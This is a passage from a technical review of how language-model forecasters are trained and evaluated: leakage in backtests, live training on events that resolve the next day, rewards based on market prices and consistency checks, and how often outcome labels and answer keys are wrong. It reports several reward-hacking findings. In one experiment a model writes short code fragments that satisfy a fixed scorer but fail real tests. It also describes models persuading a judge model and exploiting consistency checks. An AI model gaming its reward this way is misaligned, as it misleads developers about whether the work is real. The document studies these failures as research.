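Zhang and Stadie applied this check to questions that the models could not have memorised. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3 on market questions from ForecastBench, using only those that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. This left 332 to 767 questions per model. They split each model's questions by date into an earlier and a later half, and compared the model's Brier score with the human crowd's in each half.

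Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual check would have flagged all four for leakage, although none of the outcomes should have been in their training text.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the decline in accuracy to recency. A model's training text contains more legitimate information about the weeks just after its cutoff than about the following year. If the text ends in December, it may include the latest polls for a January election but not even the candidates for one in the autumn. The model's forecasts therefore get worse for events further past the cutoff, whether or not it has memorised anything.

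This reading depends on the stated cutoffs being accurate, and the 30-day margin is shorter than the few months that Paleka and colleagues recommend. Zhang and Stadie's comparison of all five models over the same period gives the reading some support. The gaps shrank together, which would be unlikely if particular models had seen particular outcomes.

They then proved that no amount of data from an ordinary backtest can separate leakage from recency. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on events before its cutoff and 0.20 on events after it. It may have remembered no outcomes and done better on the earlier events because it knew more about that period. Or it may have remembered some outcomes, and would otherwise have scored 0.20 on the earlier events too. The forecasts and outcomes would be identical in both cases, so adding more questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely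 but would not help estimate the model's score without its memory.

Equal scores before and after the cutoff also aren't evidence that a backtest is clean. A model might score 0.20 in both periods when, without memory, it would have scored 0.25 on the earlier events.

The proof assumes only that leakage does not worsen the average score before the cutoff and that there is no leakage after it. Since the worst possible Brier score is 1, leakage in this example could have improved the score by anything from 0 to 0.85. If we also assume that the model without leakage would have done at least as well as a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, then leakage improved the score by at most 0.10. That limit is still about five times the 0.02 improvement that Turtel and colleagues got from training gpt-oss-120b on outcomes.

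### How much a partial memory helps

In Zhang and Stadie's description, a leak that moves the honest forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome multiplies its Brier loss by (1 − w)². They call the resulting improvement inflation:

inflation = honest Brier loss × [1 − (1 − w)²] = honest Brier loss × w(2 − w)

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.6 and the event happens. If w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 0.8 and the loss falls from 0.16 to 0.04. That is three-quarters of the gain from full recall (w = 1). If w = 0.3, the model gets 51% of that gain.

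Under the formula, leakage also has the largest effect on surprising outcomes. If the honest forecast was 0.1 and the event happened, the honest loss is 0.81, and a half-strength leak removes about 0.61 of it. If the honest forecast was 0.95, the same leak removes less than 0.002. A model that had read about most of the outcomes in a backtest could therefore gain less than one that had read about only a few upsets.

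Partial memory can also make a model look underconfident, far more so than in the earlier example of leaked hints, where its forecasts were nearly certain. Take 100 events that each had a 60% chance, of which 60 happened. A model with no leak forecasts 60% every time and has an ECE of zero. A half-strength leak moves each forecast halfway to the actual outcome, to 80% for the events that happened and 30% for the others, which raises the ECE to 0.24. A developer who responded by making the model's forecasts more extreme would make it overconfident about real future events.

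### Two ways to measure a leak

Forecasts and outcomes alone are not enough, so Zhang and Stadie propose two methods from economics that add information from outside the backtest.

Regression discontinuity tests for a sudden jump in forecasting error at the model's training cutoff. Forecasting ability should change gradually as events get further away, but the model's memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If its Brier score worsens gradually from 0.14 to 0.16 over the months before the cutoff and then jumps to 0.20, the jump of 0.04 is leakage. Li and colleagues saw forecasts worsen sharply at each model's cutoff, which is evidence of such leakage.

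The method requires an accurate cutoff date and measures leakage only close to it. Extending the estimate to older events requires an assumption about how the model's ability without leakage changes over time, and that assumption did not hold in Zhang and Stadie's data on programming problems. The jump at the cutoff can also underestimate leakage, because the web may contain little about events from the last weeks before the cutoff, and some events are practically decided before the cutoff but formally resolve after it.

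Difference-in-differences uses a comparison model that has not seen the outcomes. Suppose the tested model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.21 on questions from after it, where lower is better, while the comparison model scores 0.19 and 0.23 on the same questions. The comparison model's score worsens by 0.04, which estimates the effect of recency. The tested model's score worsens by 0.06, so the other 0.02 is leakage, and the tested model's corrected score for the earlier period is 0.17.

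The two models don't have to be equally good, but their performance without leakage has to change by the same amount between the periods. This is hard to verify because nobody can observe how the tested model would perform without leakage in the period before its cutoff. A weak comparison model is especially risky because it may know too little about current affairs for recency to affect it much. The effect of recency on the tested model would then look like leakage.

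### A test with planted leaks

To test the methods, Zhang and Stadie created leaks of known size. They continued training two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on 95 million tokens of text, including news-style documents about questions that had already resolved. One copy's documents stated the outcomes. The other copy got the same documents without the outcomes, so it gained the same recent knowledge but no answers. The researchers randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents stating its outcome.

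The copies' Brier scores were about equal on questions with no such document. One document improved the score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04 and 64 by about 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well, but it overestimated the effect on the hardest questions, where the model absorbed less of the leaked information.

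The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the copy that had seen the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. But the true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question, less than half the larger jump. This is partly because 83% of the outcomes in the documents were "no", so that copy learned to lean towards "no" in general. This did little harm to its forecasts before the cutoff but made them worse afterwards. The jump therefore combines the benefit of remembered answers with the effect of a bias learned from the same documents.

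### What the methods found in current models

Zhang and Stadie found little sign of leakage in most of the commercial and open models they tested. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had no significant jump at their own cutoffs compared with two models whose training text ran past all the tested dates. In a separate analysis, five models did better on older questions, but the difference was no longer significant after a correction using GPT-5 as the comparison model. For one of them, Qwen3.5-35B, replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the leakage estimate to 0.055, as expected with a weak comparison model.

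These results do not rule out smaller leaks. In the five-model analysis, the smallest effects the tests could reliably detect were between 0.046 and 0.098. Even the lower figure is more than twice the gain of 0.02 from training on outcomes, so leakage could produce a gain of that size in a backtest that passes this audit.

The one positive finding came from a more sensitive comparison with stored forecasts. ForecastBench had kept forecasts that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 made before the events, so they could not contain leakage. Measured against them, GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.124. The estimate is based on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the comparison with other companies' models had shown a smaller, non-significant change of 0.034. Zhang and Stadie call the result a "contamination footprint, not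 an accusation".

The corrections work for average scores but not for the ECE, because the ECE depends on how forecasts are grouped and a leak moves them between groups. The paper's main evidence on calibration comes from a third method, which detects leaks by rewording each question and looking for a link between a model's forecasts and its remaining errors. This method failed at first because the models were so overconfident. To match the outcomes, Zhang and Stadie had to divide the log-odds of the forecasts by about 8, which turns a stated 99% into roughly 64%. They recommend using stored forecasts instead of a backtest whenever a developer can wait for the outcomes.

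## Can a model be trained on events as they happen?

A developer who stores a model's forecasts can train the model on them if the outcomes arrive before the model is out of date. FutureWorld, which Han and colleagues presented in April 2026, does this with questions that resolve the next day. The outcome cannot leak through the model's memory or searches because nobody has published it when the model makes its forecast.

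### One day in FutureWorld

Each day, a program collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions. A language model removes questions that are ambiguous, sensitive or of little practical value, which leaves about 2,050. The program then picks 500, balancing topics and avoiding near-duplicates.

As in the earlier Dallas temperature example, the model searches the web and forecasts each question four times in the evening, and a program scores the forecasts a day later. An answer with no valid probability gets −1, the worst possible reward. The system saves every rollout in full, including the searches and their results, so the GRPO update can reinforce better searches as well as better reasoning.

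Han and colleagues trained three small models this way for eight days: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They saved a copy of each model every day and later tested all the copies on the same questions, so differences in question difficulty between days did not affect the comparison. Accuracy generally rose with each day of training, while the Brier score and ECE fell. The paper graphs these changes but does not state their size. In a shorter test with Qwen2.5-3B, asking more questions per day generally gave better results.

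Some of the improvement may have little to do with judging probabilities. Han and colleagues also gave the models one day of questions in other formats, such as multiple choice, after using GPT-5.5 to select relatively easy ones. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before training | After eight days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 13.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.0 | 52.1 |

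The untrained Qwen2.5-3B scored zero mainly because it did not follow the required answer format. The only model that started with a good score did not improve. In the main test, an answer without a valid probability counted as a forecast of 50%, so learning the format could have improved the Brier score there too.

The update method is another reason for caution. Han and colleagues normalise the rewards within each group of four, and in standard GRPO this includes the division that pushes forecasts to extremes. ECE still fell, but eight days may be too short for the problem to appear. The models made forecasts on 4,000 questions, and if outcomes arrived at the rate the team measured over five days, about 2,600 of these produced a reward, half as many as in the offline run behind *Future-as-Label*.

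### What a delay costs

Suppose a training run lasts 60 days and sends out 500 questions every evening, starting on day 0. The table shows how much feedback the model gets if every outcome arrives on time.

| Time to resolution | First outcomes | Questions resolved by day 60 | Successive corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Day 1 | 30,000 | 60 |
| 7 days | Day 7 | 27,000 | 8 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 15,500 | 2 |
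| 6 months | After the run | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how many times the model can forecast, learn from the outcome and forecast again with its new weights. With 30-day questions, the model learns nothing until day 30. The forecasts it makes after that first update resolve on day 60, so the developer finds out only at the end whether the correction worked. Asking more questions each day produces more outcomes but doesn't add more rounds of correction.

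Offline training avoids the wait for questions to resolve. Live training is most practical for questions that resolve within days, and FutureWorld and a similar system from Chen and colleagues both use a one-day horizon. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that questions that take months to resolve would make each round of improvement slow and costly.

### Why old forecasts are imperfect training material

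GRPO improves a model using a sample of its current outputs. In live training, the sample comes from an earlier version of the model, because forecasts can't be scored until their questions resolve. With daily updates, that version is about one update old for one-day questions and about 30 updates old for 30-day questions.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the old version's rollouts gave 80% and 95%. On average, the 80% forecast scores better, so reinforcing it would have improved the old version. But if the current model has already come down to 70%, making the reasoning behind 80% more likely pulls it away from the correct probability.

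The standard correction is an importance ratio, which is the probability of a rollout under the current model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. If the current model is a quarter as likely as the earlier version to produce a rollout, that rollout counts a quarter as much. A second safeguard, clipping, ignores a rollout once the ratio has passed a set limit, such as 0.8 or 1.2, in the direction that the reward favours. This prevents a single batch from moving the model too far. Chen and colleagues include both in their update formula.

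These corrections work best when the two versions are similar, because small differences in token probabilities multiply across a rollout that may contain thousands of tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% less likely under the current model, the ratio for the whole rollout is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the rollout has almost no influence. Other rollouts can get very large ratios and dominate the update. Weighting also can't be used to estimate how a line of reasoning would have scored if the old version never produced it.

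A different solution is to leave the language model unchanged and train only a small component that combines forecasts. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Tomorrow Becomes Today*, do this for numerical series. Their system stores forecasts from several numerical models and a language model's alternative plans for combining and adjusting them. When the true value arrives, the system scores all the stored alternatives, including those it did not use, and updates how much it relies on each source. This scoring assumes that the choice of forecast does not affect the outcome. The system had the best average rank among fifteen methods across eight subject areas and beat a version with fixed rules in all eight. But these tests measured errors in predicted numbers, so they do not show whether such a component can correct stated probabilities.

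### Storing the evidence instead of the forecast

EvoForesight, a system Chen and colleagues presented in October 2026, avoids training on outdated forecasts by splitting the work between two teams of agents. While a question is open, a search team gathers evidence and the system saves it. After the question resolves, a prediction team makes new forecasts from the saved evidence, and the system rewards them based on the outcome. These forecasts come from the current model, which can practise on the same question repeatedly without finding the answer online.

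This is close to offline training, except that the system collects the evidence before the event, so it does not have to reconstruct it from an archive. The drawback is that the reinforcement learning improves only how the model uses evidence, whereas FutureWorld also trains the model to search.

Chen and colleagues tested two ways of updating the weights. One was to fine-tune a model on its successful forecasts. Over two rounds with GLM-4.7-Flash, the Brier score fell from 0.651 to 0.636 and then to 0.630. These scores apparently add up the errors over all options. The model's error on numerical forecasts, relative to a reference, fell from 1.02 to 0.99 and then to 0.98. The second round used 1,000 examples, up from 600 in the first, so the further gain may have come from the extra data rather than from repeating the cycle.

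The other method, reinforcement learning with GRPO, raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.3 points for each of two models and improved their scores on numerical questions by 0.31 and 0.38. Chen and colleagues interpret the larger gains on numerical questions as better calibration. However, the numerical score also rewards narrower ranges, so a model can improve its score without becoming better calibrated.

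The reward stated in EvoForesight does not encourage honest probabilities, because it checks only whether the option with the highest probability was correct. The formula also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. EvoForesight shows that a system can keep learning from new events, but it does not test live training with a proper scoring rule.

### Which outcomes arrive in time?

Over five days, FutureWorld could not find the outcomes of 35.65% of its questions on the evening they were due. Waiting one more evening reduced the share to 20%, which would recover about 78 outcomes in a batch of 500. But for training, the system discards every question whose outcome is not available on the first evening.

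Dropping questions whose outcomes arrive late wastes data, and it also biases training if those outcomes are not a random sample. Han and colleagues explain that some events are postponed or cancelled and that some government sources publish their records days late. Suppose 100 events are scheduled for tomorrow, each with a 70% chance of happening. The program finds all 70 that happen but only 10 of the 30 that do not, because websites have not yet been updated for the other 20. Of the 80 questions left for training, 87.5% resolved "yes". A model that learns to predict 87.5% looks perfectly calibrated on those questions, but its Brier score on all 100 events is 0.24, worse than the 0.21 it would get by predicting 70%.

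Questions with longer deadlines have the same bias as in offline data, because a "yes" can arrive on any day but a "no" usually has to wait for the deadline. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether something will happen within 60 days, each with a 30% chance of "yes", and the events are spread evenly over the period. By day 30, about 15 questions have resolved, all of them "yes". Training on these outcomes as they arrive would teach the model that such events always happen. To prevent this, a developer can hold back every reward until the deadline, even when the answer is already known. This gives up the early feedback, so the delay has the full effect shown in the table.

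Using only questions that resolve tomorrow avoids most of this bias but narrows what the model learns. It trains on temperatures, prices and scheduled events, but not on judging how a negotiation might develop over several months. The mix of questions also changes with the calendar. When Han and colleagues tested six leading agents on four consecutive days, all six did much worse on the third day. They attribute such shifts to weekends and holidays, when markets close and there are more sports events. A live run has to take questions in the order they come, so it can't shuffle them to even out these differences as an offline run can.

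EvoForesight adds its own selection effect by identifying the types of question the model most often gets wrong and writing more of them. Accuracy on these questions fell from 0.60 to 0.53, so they were harder. But a model can be wrong often and still be well calibrated, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this method can miss overconfidence.

### Later market prices

One way to shorten the wait is to score a forecast against the market price a week later. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and next week's price is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. A forecast of 70% gets a squared error of 0.01 either way. Scored against the final outcome, it would get 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If prices are unbiased, the average later price equals the event's probability given what is known today. The best forecast is then the same for both targets, but the price is much less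 noisy.

A model trained on market prices also learns the market's mistakes. If events priced at 10% happen only 5% of the time, the model will learn to assign them a 10% probability, while one trained on outcomes would learn to assign 5%. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment with ReMax, Polymarket's prices were better calibrated than any of the models' forecasts, so copying the prices would have done little harm. Markets with few traders may be less reliable, and most questions have no market.

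The model must also not see the current price. That price is usually an excellent forecast of next week's, so the model could get a good score just by copying it.

None of the training experiments described so far used later prices as the reward, although Zou and colleagues' proposal to train on the crowd's forecasts is similar. In principle, training on prices can improve a model's calibration before a question resolves, up to the market's own level. This is possible because traders gain or lose money when questions resolve, so they have a reason to learn from past outcomes.

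### The model's own revisions

A model can also compare its earlier and later forecasts on the same question. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Milkyway, an agent that does this without changing the model's weights. After each forecast, the agent writes a note recording its prediction, reasons, sources and remaining doubts. An editing program compares the notes and adds short advice for the next attempt on what to track, how to check evidence and when to remain unsure. The program is not allowed to store predicted answers or facts about the event.

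Wei and colleagues separated the value of this advice from the value of newer information by having agents forecast the same questions each day, from four days before resolution until the last day. The table shows how many points, on a scale from 0 to 100, each agent gained over that period.

| Model and date | Questions | No memory | Free-form notes | Milkyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 5 May | 35 | +0.9 | +6.0 | +14.0 |
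| GPT-5.4, 6 May | 28 | +7.8 | +7.8 | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 6 May | 28 | +3.7 | – | +13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, 6 May | 28 | +4.5 | – | +15.5 |

Milkyway improved most in every comparison, but the samples are small, and three of the four rows probably share the same questions. The paper's main example is also weaker than it appears. The agents had to forecast a figure on migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the correct answer was 4.48. Milkyway's forecast went from 35.20 to 5.46 and ended at 5.24, while the other two agents ended at about 27. But Milkyway could not use any advice until its third forecast, after it had already made the large correction. At most, the advice helped the agent keep to the right source.

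These tests scored chosen options and predicted numbers, not probabilities, so they do not measure calibration. Revisions could still provide some information about calibration, because if a forecaster uses all its information honestly, its revisions should average out to zero. Suppose a model gives 90% to a hundred questions, and a week later its average forecast for them is 75%. If the later forecasts are sound, the earlier ones were about 15 points too high, and a developer could train the model to lower them. But a model that gives 90% and never revises its forecasts passes this test, even if only 60% of the events happen. Milkyway itself uses the outcome, once known, to decide which advice to keep.

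### Graded reasoning

A third signal comes from a judge model that grades how the forecaster worked. UniPat AI, which makes the forecasting model EchoZ-1.0, uses such grades in a method called Train-on-Future. As Han and colleagues describe it, the model searches and makes forecasts on a daily cycle, and its reward depends on a rubric, a list of criteria for good research and reasoning. UniPat adjusts the rubric to agree with rankings based on outcomes, so the method still needs resolved questions, but it can train on new questions before they resolve.

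Machine Heart's article *Echo* reports that EchoZ-1.0 outperformed leading language models and human traders on a prediction leaderboard. A ranking of finished systems cannot show how much of its lead came from the grading, or whether the model's probabilities were well calibrated.

EvoForesight tests this more directly. Besides updating the weights, Chen and colleagues had a judge grade the search team's work without seeing the outcomes, then gave the agents written instructions based on the lessons. With instructions from 88 rollouts, the Brier score improved from 0.135 to 0.128, and with 262 it reached 0.122. Grading can therefore improve forecasts without using their outcomes, at least when the lessons are given as instructions. But the instructions concerned how to gather evidence, and better evidence can lower a Brier score even if calibration stays the same.

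To train a model to be calibrated, the judge's grades must reward the level of confidence that the evidence supports. If the judge gives its best grades to 90% forecasts based on polls that are right only 70% of the time, a model trained on those grades will learn to forecast 90%. A rubric can penalise a model for ignoring contrary evidence or stating certainty without a source, but only outcomes can show whether the probabilities the judge rewards are correct.

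### Logical consistency

Forecasts on related questions can contradict each other, and a program can detect this years before any of the questions resolve. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. In the simplest, the model gives the probability that an event will happen and, separately, the probability that it will not, and the two should add up to 100%. Another check multiplies the model's probability of P by its probability of Q if P happens, and the result should match its stated probability that both happen.

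The size of an inconsistency is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A model fails a check if this profit is at least 0.01 on a scale based on the log score, which corresponds to giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the simplest check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of questions generated from news.

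Correcting contradictory forecasts guarantees a slightly better score. If a model gives 70% to an event and 50% to its opposite, lowering these to 60% and 40% makes them consistent. The average Brier score of the two forecasts then falls from 0.17 to 0.16 if the event happens, and from 0.37 to 0.36 if it does not. But if the true probability is 20%, the corrected forecast of 60% is still far too high.

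Among the models Paleka and colleagues tested, those with more consistent forecasts generally had better Brier scores. Results on the conditional probability check correlated most strongly with Brier scores, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on those from news. The check on opposites was much less reliable, at 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the relationship probably reflects general ability, since error rates on a test of college-level knowledge also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The comparison covered only a few forecasters.

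Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. This improved its results on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its results on other checks or its accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. They also warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to exploit the measure. For example, a model that always answers 50% passes the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. It fails the check on conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Using many different checks makes the measure harder to exploit. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) addresses how to make related forecasts consistent without making them less accurate.

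Consistency checks are attractive mainly because they work for distant events. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and combined them into 3,000 checks, which a developer could use for training today. This training could remove contradictions from a model's long-term forecasts, but it could not teach the model how often such events happen, because a model whose forecasts are wrong but consistent with each other passes every check.

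Training on outcomes can improve consistency as a side effect. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, although the reward did not measure consistency.

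## Are real outcomes more reliable labels than answers fixed by researchers?

A developer who trains on real outcomes has to wait for events to happen or hide the outcomes of past events from the model. Neither step is necessary with answers fixed by researchers, so outcomes are worth the extra work only if they make better labels.

### The case for outcomes

An answer key contains what its writers believed, often based on books or websites that the model may also have read. If the text is wrong, a model that memorised the mistake earns full marks for repeating it with 100% confidence. No such text exists for an event that has not happened yet, so neither the question writer nor the model can already know the answer, provided that no information about the outcome leaks.

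The resolver that Turtel and colleagues used in *Future-as-Label* reads later news, which gives it evidence that a judge model lacks. It is not given the forecasts, and training does not change it, so the model cannot raise its reward by persuading it. A model scored by a judge can raise its reward that way, because training leads it to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. Turtel and colleagues conclude that a resolver's mistakes add noise but do not create rewards that depend on the model's own behaviour.

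### Tested programs and judged programs

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) compares labels from a judge with what it calls "reality-settled" labels. Reddy and Karmakar used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write short Python programs. In three of the four runs, the reward came from a simple statistical scorer that predicted how well each program would do on its tests from features of its code. They kept the scorer fixed in one of these runs. In the other two, they updated it every 25 steps using 10% of the latest programs, one with a language model's estimates of their quality and the other with real test results. In the fourth run, the reward was each program's actual test result.

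| Source of the reward | Average reward at the end | Real test score at the end | Best real test score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scorer | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Scorer updated with a judge's estimates | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Scorer updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Tests on every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the fixed scorer, the model came to write fragments of about 17 tokens that earned high rewards but failed almost every test. Updating the scorer with a judge's estimates prevented much of this, and updating it with test results prevented more. The judge's estimates were off by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

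These figures come from one run per method, and the experiment concerns programs rather than world events. It also does not compare outcomes with stored answers. The dataset came with tests written before training began, so they are closer to an answer key than to an election result. The experiment supports checking a model's work over asking another model's opinion of it, but a good answer key also allows such checks. Turtel and colleagues' point about persuasion also applies to stored answers, because a model cannot change a stored answer by being persuasive.

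A smaller experiment by Reddy and Karmakar did involve probabilities. They used a statistical model to estimate the chance that an artificial program would produce at least two of eight target outputs, and refitted it on the results over twelve rounds. Calibration error fell from 0.0064 to 0.0039 and discrimination rose from 0.051 to 0.101, so the probabilities became both more extreme and more accurate. But the description doesn't compare this model with one refitted on a judge's labels.

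### People still decide what counts

An outcome becomes a label only when someone applies a written rule to it. On Polymarket, each market's rule defines what counts as the event and often which sources settle it, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026). Someone then proposes an outcome and posts a bond. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, it becomes final. If someone does, holders of the digital token UMA may vote on the answer.

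*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a prediction market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. It attracted more than $200 million in trades. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces did not match or that there was no tie. In the final ruling, voters chose "no". More evidence would not have settled the dispute, because everyone could see what he had worn and the label depended on what the voters thought a suit was.

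In June 2026, traders disputed a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran because the rule required "permanent" peace and an interim agreement might not qualify, according to Dina (2026) in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. Sometimes the available answers do not fit what happened. After the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market could record only one winner, according to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025). People who own many UMA tokens can also influence the rulings, according to the same paper.

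Rules can also change while people are forecasting. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) traced 185,550 Polymarket questions up to the end of November 2025. The markets' creators had issued 1,549 clarifications, which affected 1,350 questions (0.7%). About 83% came after the formal request for an outcome but before anyone proposed one. Newer markets usually make this request when they open, so traders had probably already been forecasting under the old wording.

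If an offline training dataset stores only the final wording of a question's resolution rule, a model asked to forecast as of an earlier date will see any clarification added since then. Creators may write clarifications in response to events, so the new wording can hint at what happened. Nechepurenko's records include the dated versions of the rule for nearly every change, so a developer could show the model the version in force on the forecast date.

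Changing a question's deadline can change its label without making the label wrong. Starship lifted off on 20 April 2023, so a question with a deadline of 19 April would have resolved "no" and one with a deadline of 1 May would have resolved "yes". In the suit market, by contrast, a careful reader could defend either answer, and it is unclear what probability an honest forecaster should give.

### How often are recorded outcomes wrong?

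Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed outcomes, or 1.0%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports a dispute rate of about 1.5% for proposals to UMA's system. Both figures measure how often proposals are disputed, not how often they are wrong. A dispute can end with the voters confirming the original proposal, and a mistake can go unchallenged if few people have money at stake.

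In one group of markets between September and November 2025, the first proposal matched the final ruling 99.8% to 99.9% of the time. An unchallenged proposal automatically becomes the ruling, so this figure mostly reflects how rarely challenges succeed, not how accurate the proposals are.

Wen and colleagues asked five language models to decide 259 disputed markets that had since resolved, after searching for information from before the ruling. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the ruling in 89.6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, and a search version of GPT-4o in 71.4%. Some of the disagreements may be voters' mistakes and others the models'. Even if the voters were wrong every time DeepSeek disagreed with them, only about a tenth of the 1% of markets that are disputed would be mislabeled, or about one label in a thousand.

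For researchers who use Polymarket's questions, the larger unknown is therefore how many undisputed rulings are wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that the site has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial rulings, but give no overall rate. Polymarket's traders have a financial reason to check its rulings, whereas nobody loses money if a language model makes a mistake when resolving questions for a training set.

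Bosse and colleagues had three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro resolve each of their 1,499 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 on which the agents disagreed. An expert forecaster carefully resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors in the automated answers. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions should have had no answer because the required data did not exist. With such a small sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%.

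The method annuls too few questions. The system annulled five of the 1,499 questions, all by Opus. The expert would have annulled three of the 100 in the sample, which suggests about 45 in the whole set. Bosse and colleagues explain that Gemini tends to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allow that source. Metaculus, where people resolve the questions, has annulled about 8% of them. Its rate may be higher because its questions are worse, or because people there more readily admit that a question has no valid answer.

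Paleka and colleagues report error rates of 1% to 5% for an earlier set of generated questions that a program resolved with the search engine Perplexity. Chandak and colleagues found 95% accuracy for OpenForesight, but they used Qwen3-32B rather than human reviewers to check it. Qwen may have wrongly marked some of the other 5% as errors, and the check would not catch a false statement in the source article. The team filtered its test questions more strictly, keeping only those that Grok 4.1 Fast could answer correctly with web search. This filter removed 15% of the first 1,000 test questions, but the team did not apply it to the training questions.

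### How often are answer keys wrong?

MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects. Experts re-examined a sample of it for MMLU-Redux and estimated that 6.49% of the questions contain errors, according to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model. The rate depends on the sample, and *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) found flaws in only nine (2.4%) of the 373 MMLU questions it matched to the experts' labels.

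A flawed question does not always have a wrong stored answer. *Jais 3* also audited a version of MMLU in five Arabic dialects and removed 6.0% of its 15,675 questions. The stored answer was the main problem in about half of these, while the rest had faults in the question or the options. That puts wrong answers at about 3% of the test. The audit could not detect a flaw in a question that all of its chosen models answered correctly, so the real share may be higher.

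Short factual questions have similar problems. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut OpenAI's SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. It dropped most of them for reasons such as repetition, but it removed 101 of the 1,218 that remained when it dealt with conflicting sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score then rose from 54.0% to 56.1%, and it reached 58.4% after acceptable ranges replaced exact numerical answers. Before these changes, the test marked the model wrong on some questions where its answer may have been as good as the stored one.

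This table sets the rates side by side. They do not measure quite the same thing.

| Labels | What the check counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket outcomes (Nechepurenko) | Proposals that someone disputed | 1.0% |
| Outcomes found with Perplexity (Paleka and colleagues) | Wrong outcomes | 1–5% |
| Outcomes found by Gemini and Opus (Bosse and colleagues) | Wrong outcomes and missed annulments | 4% |
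| OpenForesight (Chandak and colleagues) | Answers that a model did not match with the article in view | 5% |
| MMLU (*Jais 3*) | Questions with any error | 6.5% |
| MMLU in Arabic dialects (*Jais 3*) | Questions that the audit removed | 6.0% |
| SimpleQA, after earlier filters (*SimpleQA Verified*) | Questions removed over conflicting sources | 8.3% |

The error rates for fixed answers look slightly higher, but they include ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers. If we count only clearly wrong labels, Bosse and colleagues' resolver made two mistakes in 100, and the Arabic test has about three in 100. These figures do not show that recorded outcomes are more accurate than a decent answer key.

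Difficult tests can be much less reliable. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections, and Claude Fable 5's from 47.0% to 75.7%. Most of the errors the auditors identified were in the benchmark. On three other physics tests, they examined 152 cases and blamed the model in only four.

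The 152 were audited cases, not a random sample of questions, so they don't show that 97% of the answers on those tests are wrong. But when a strong model disagrees with the answer key, the key is often wrong, even if errors are rare overall. Suppose a model answers 98% of questions correctly and 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. The model will be marked wrong on about 7% of the questions, and its answer will be right on about 70% of those. As models improve, a larger share of what looks like overconfidence comes from wrong labels.

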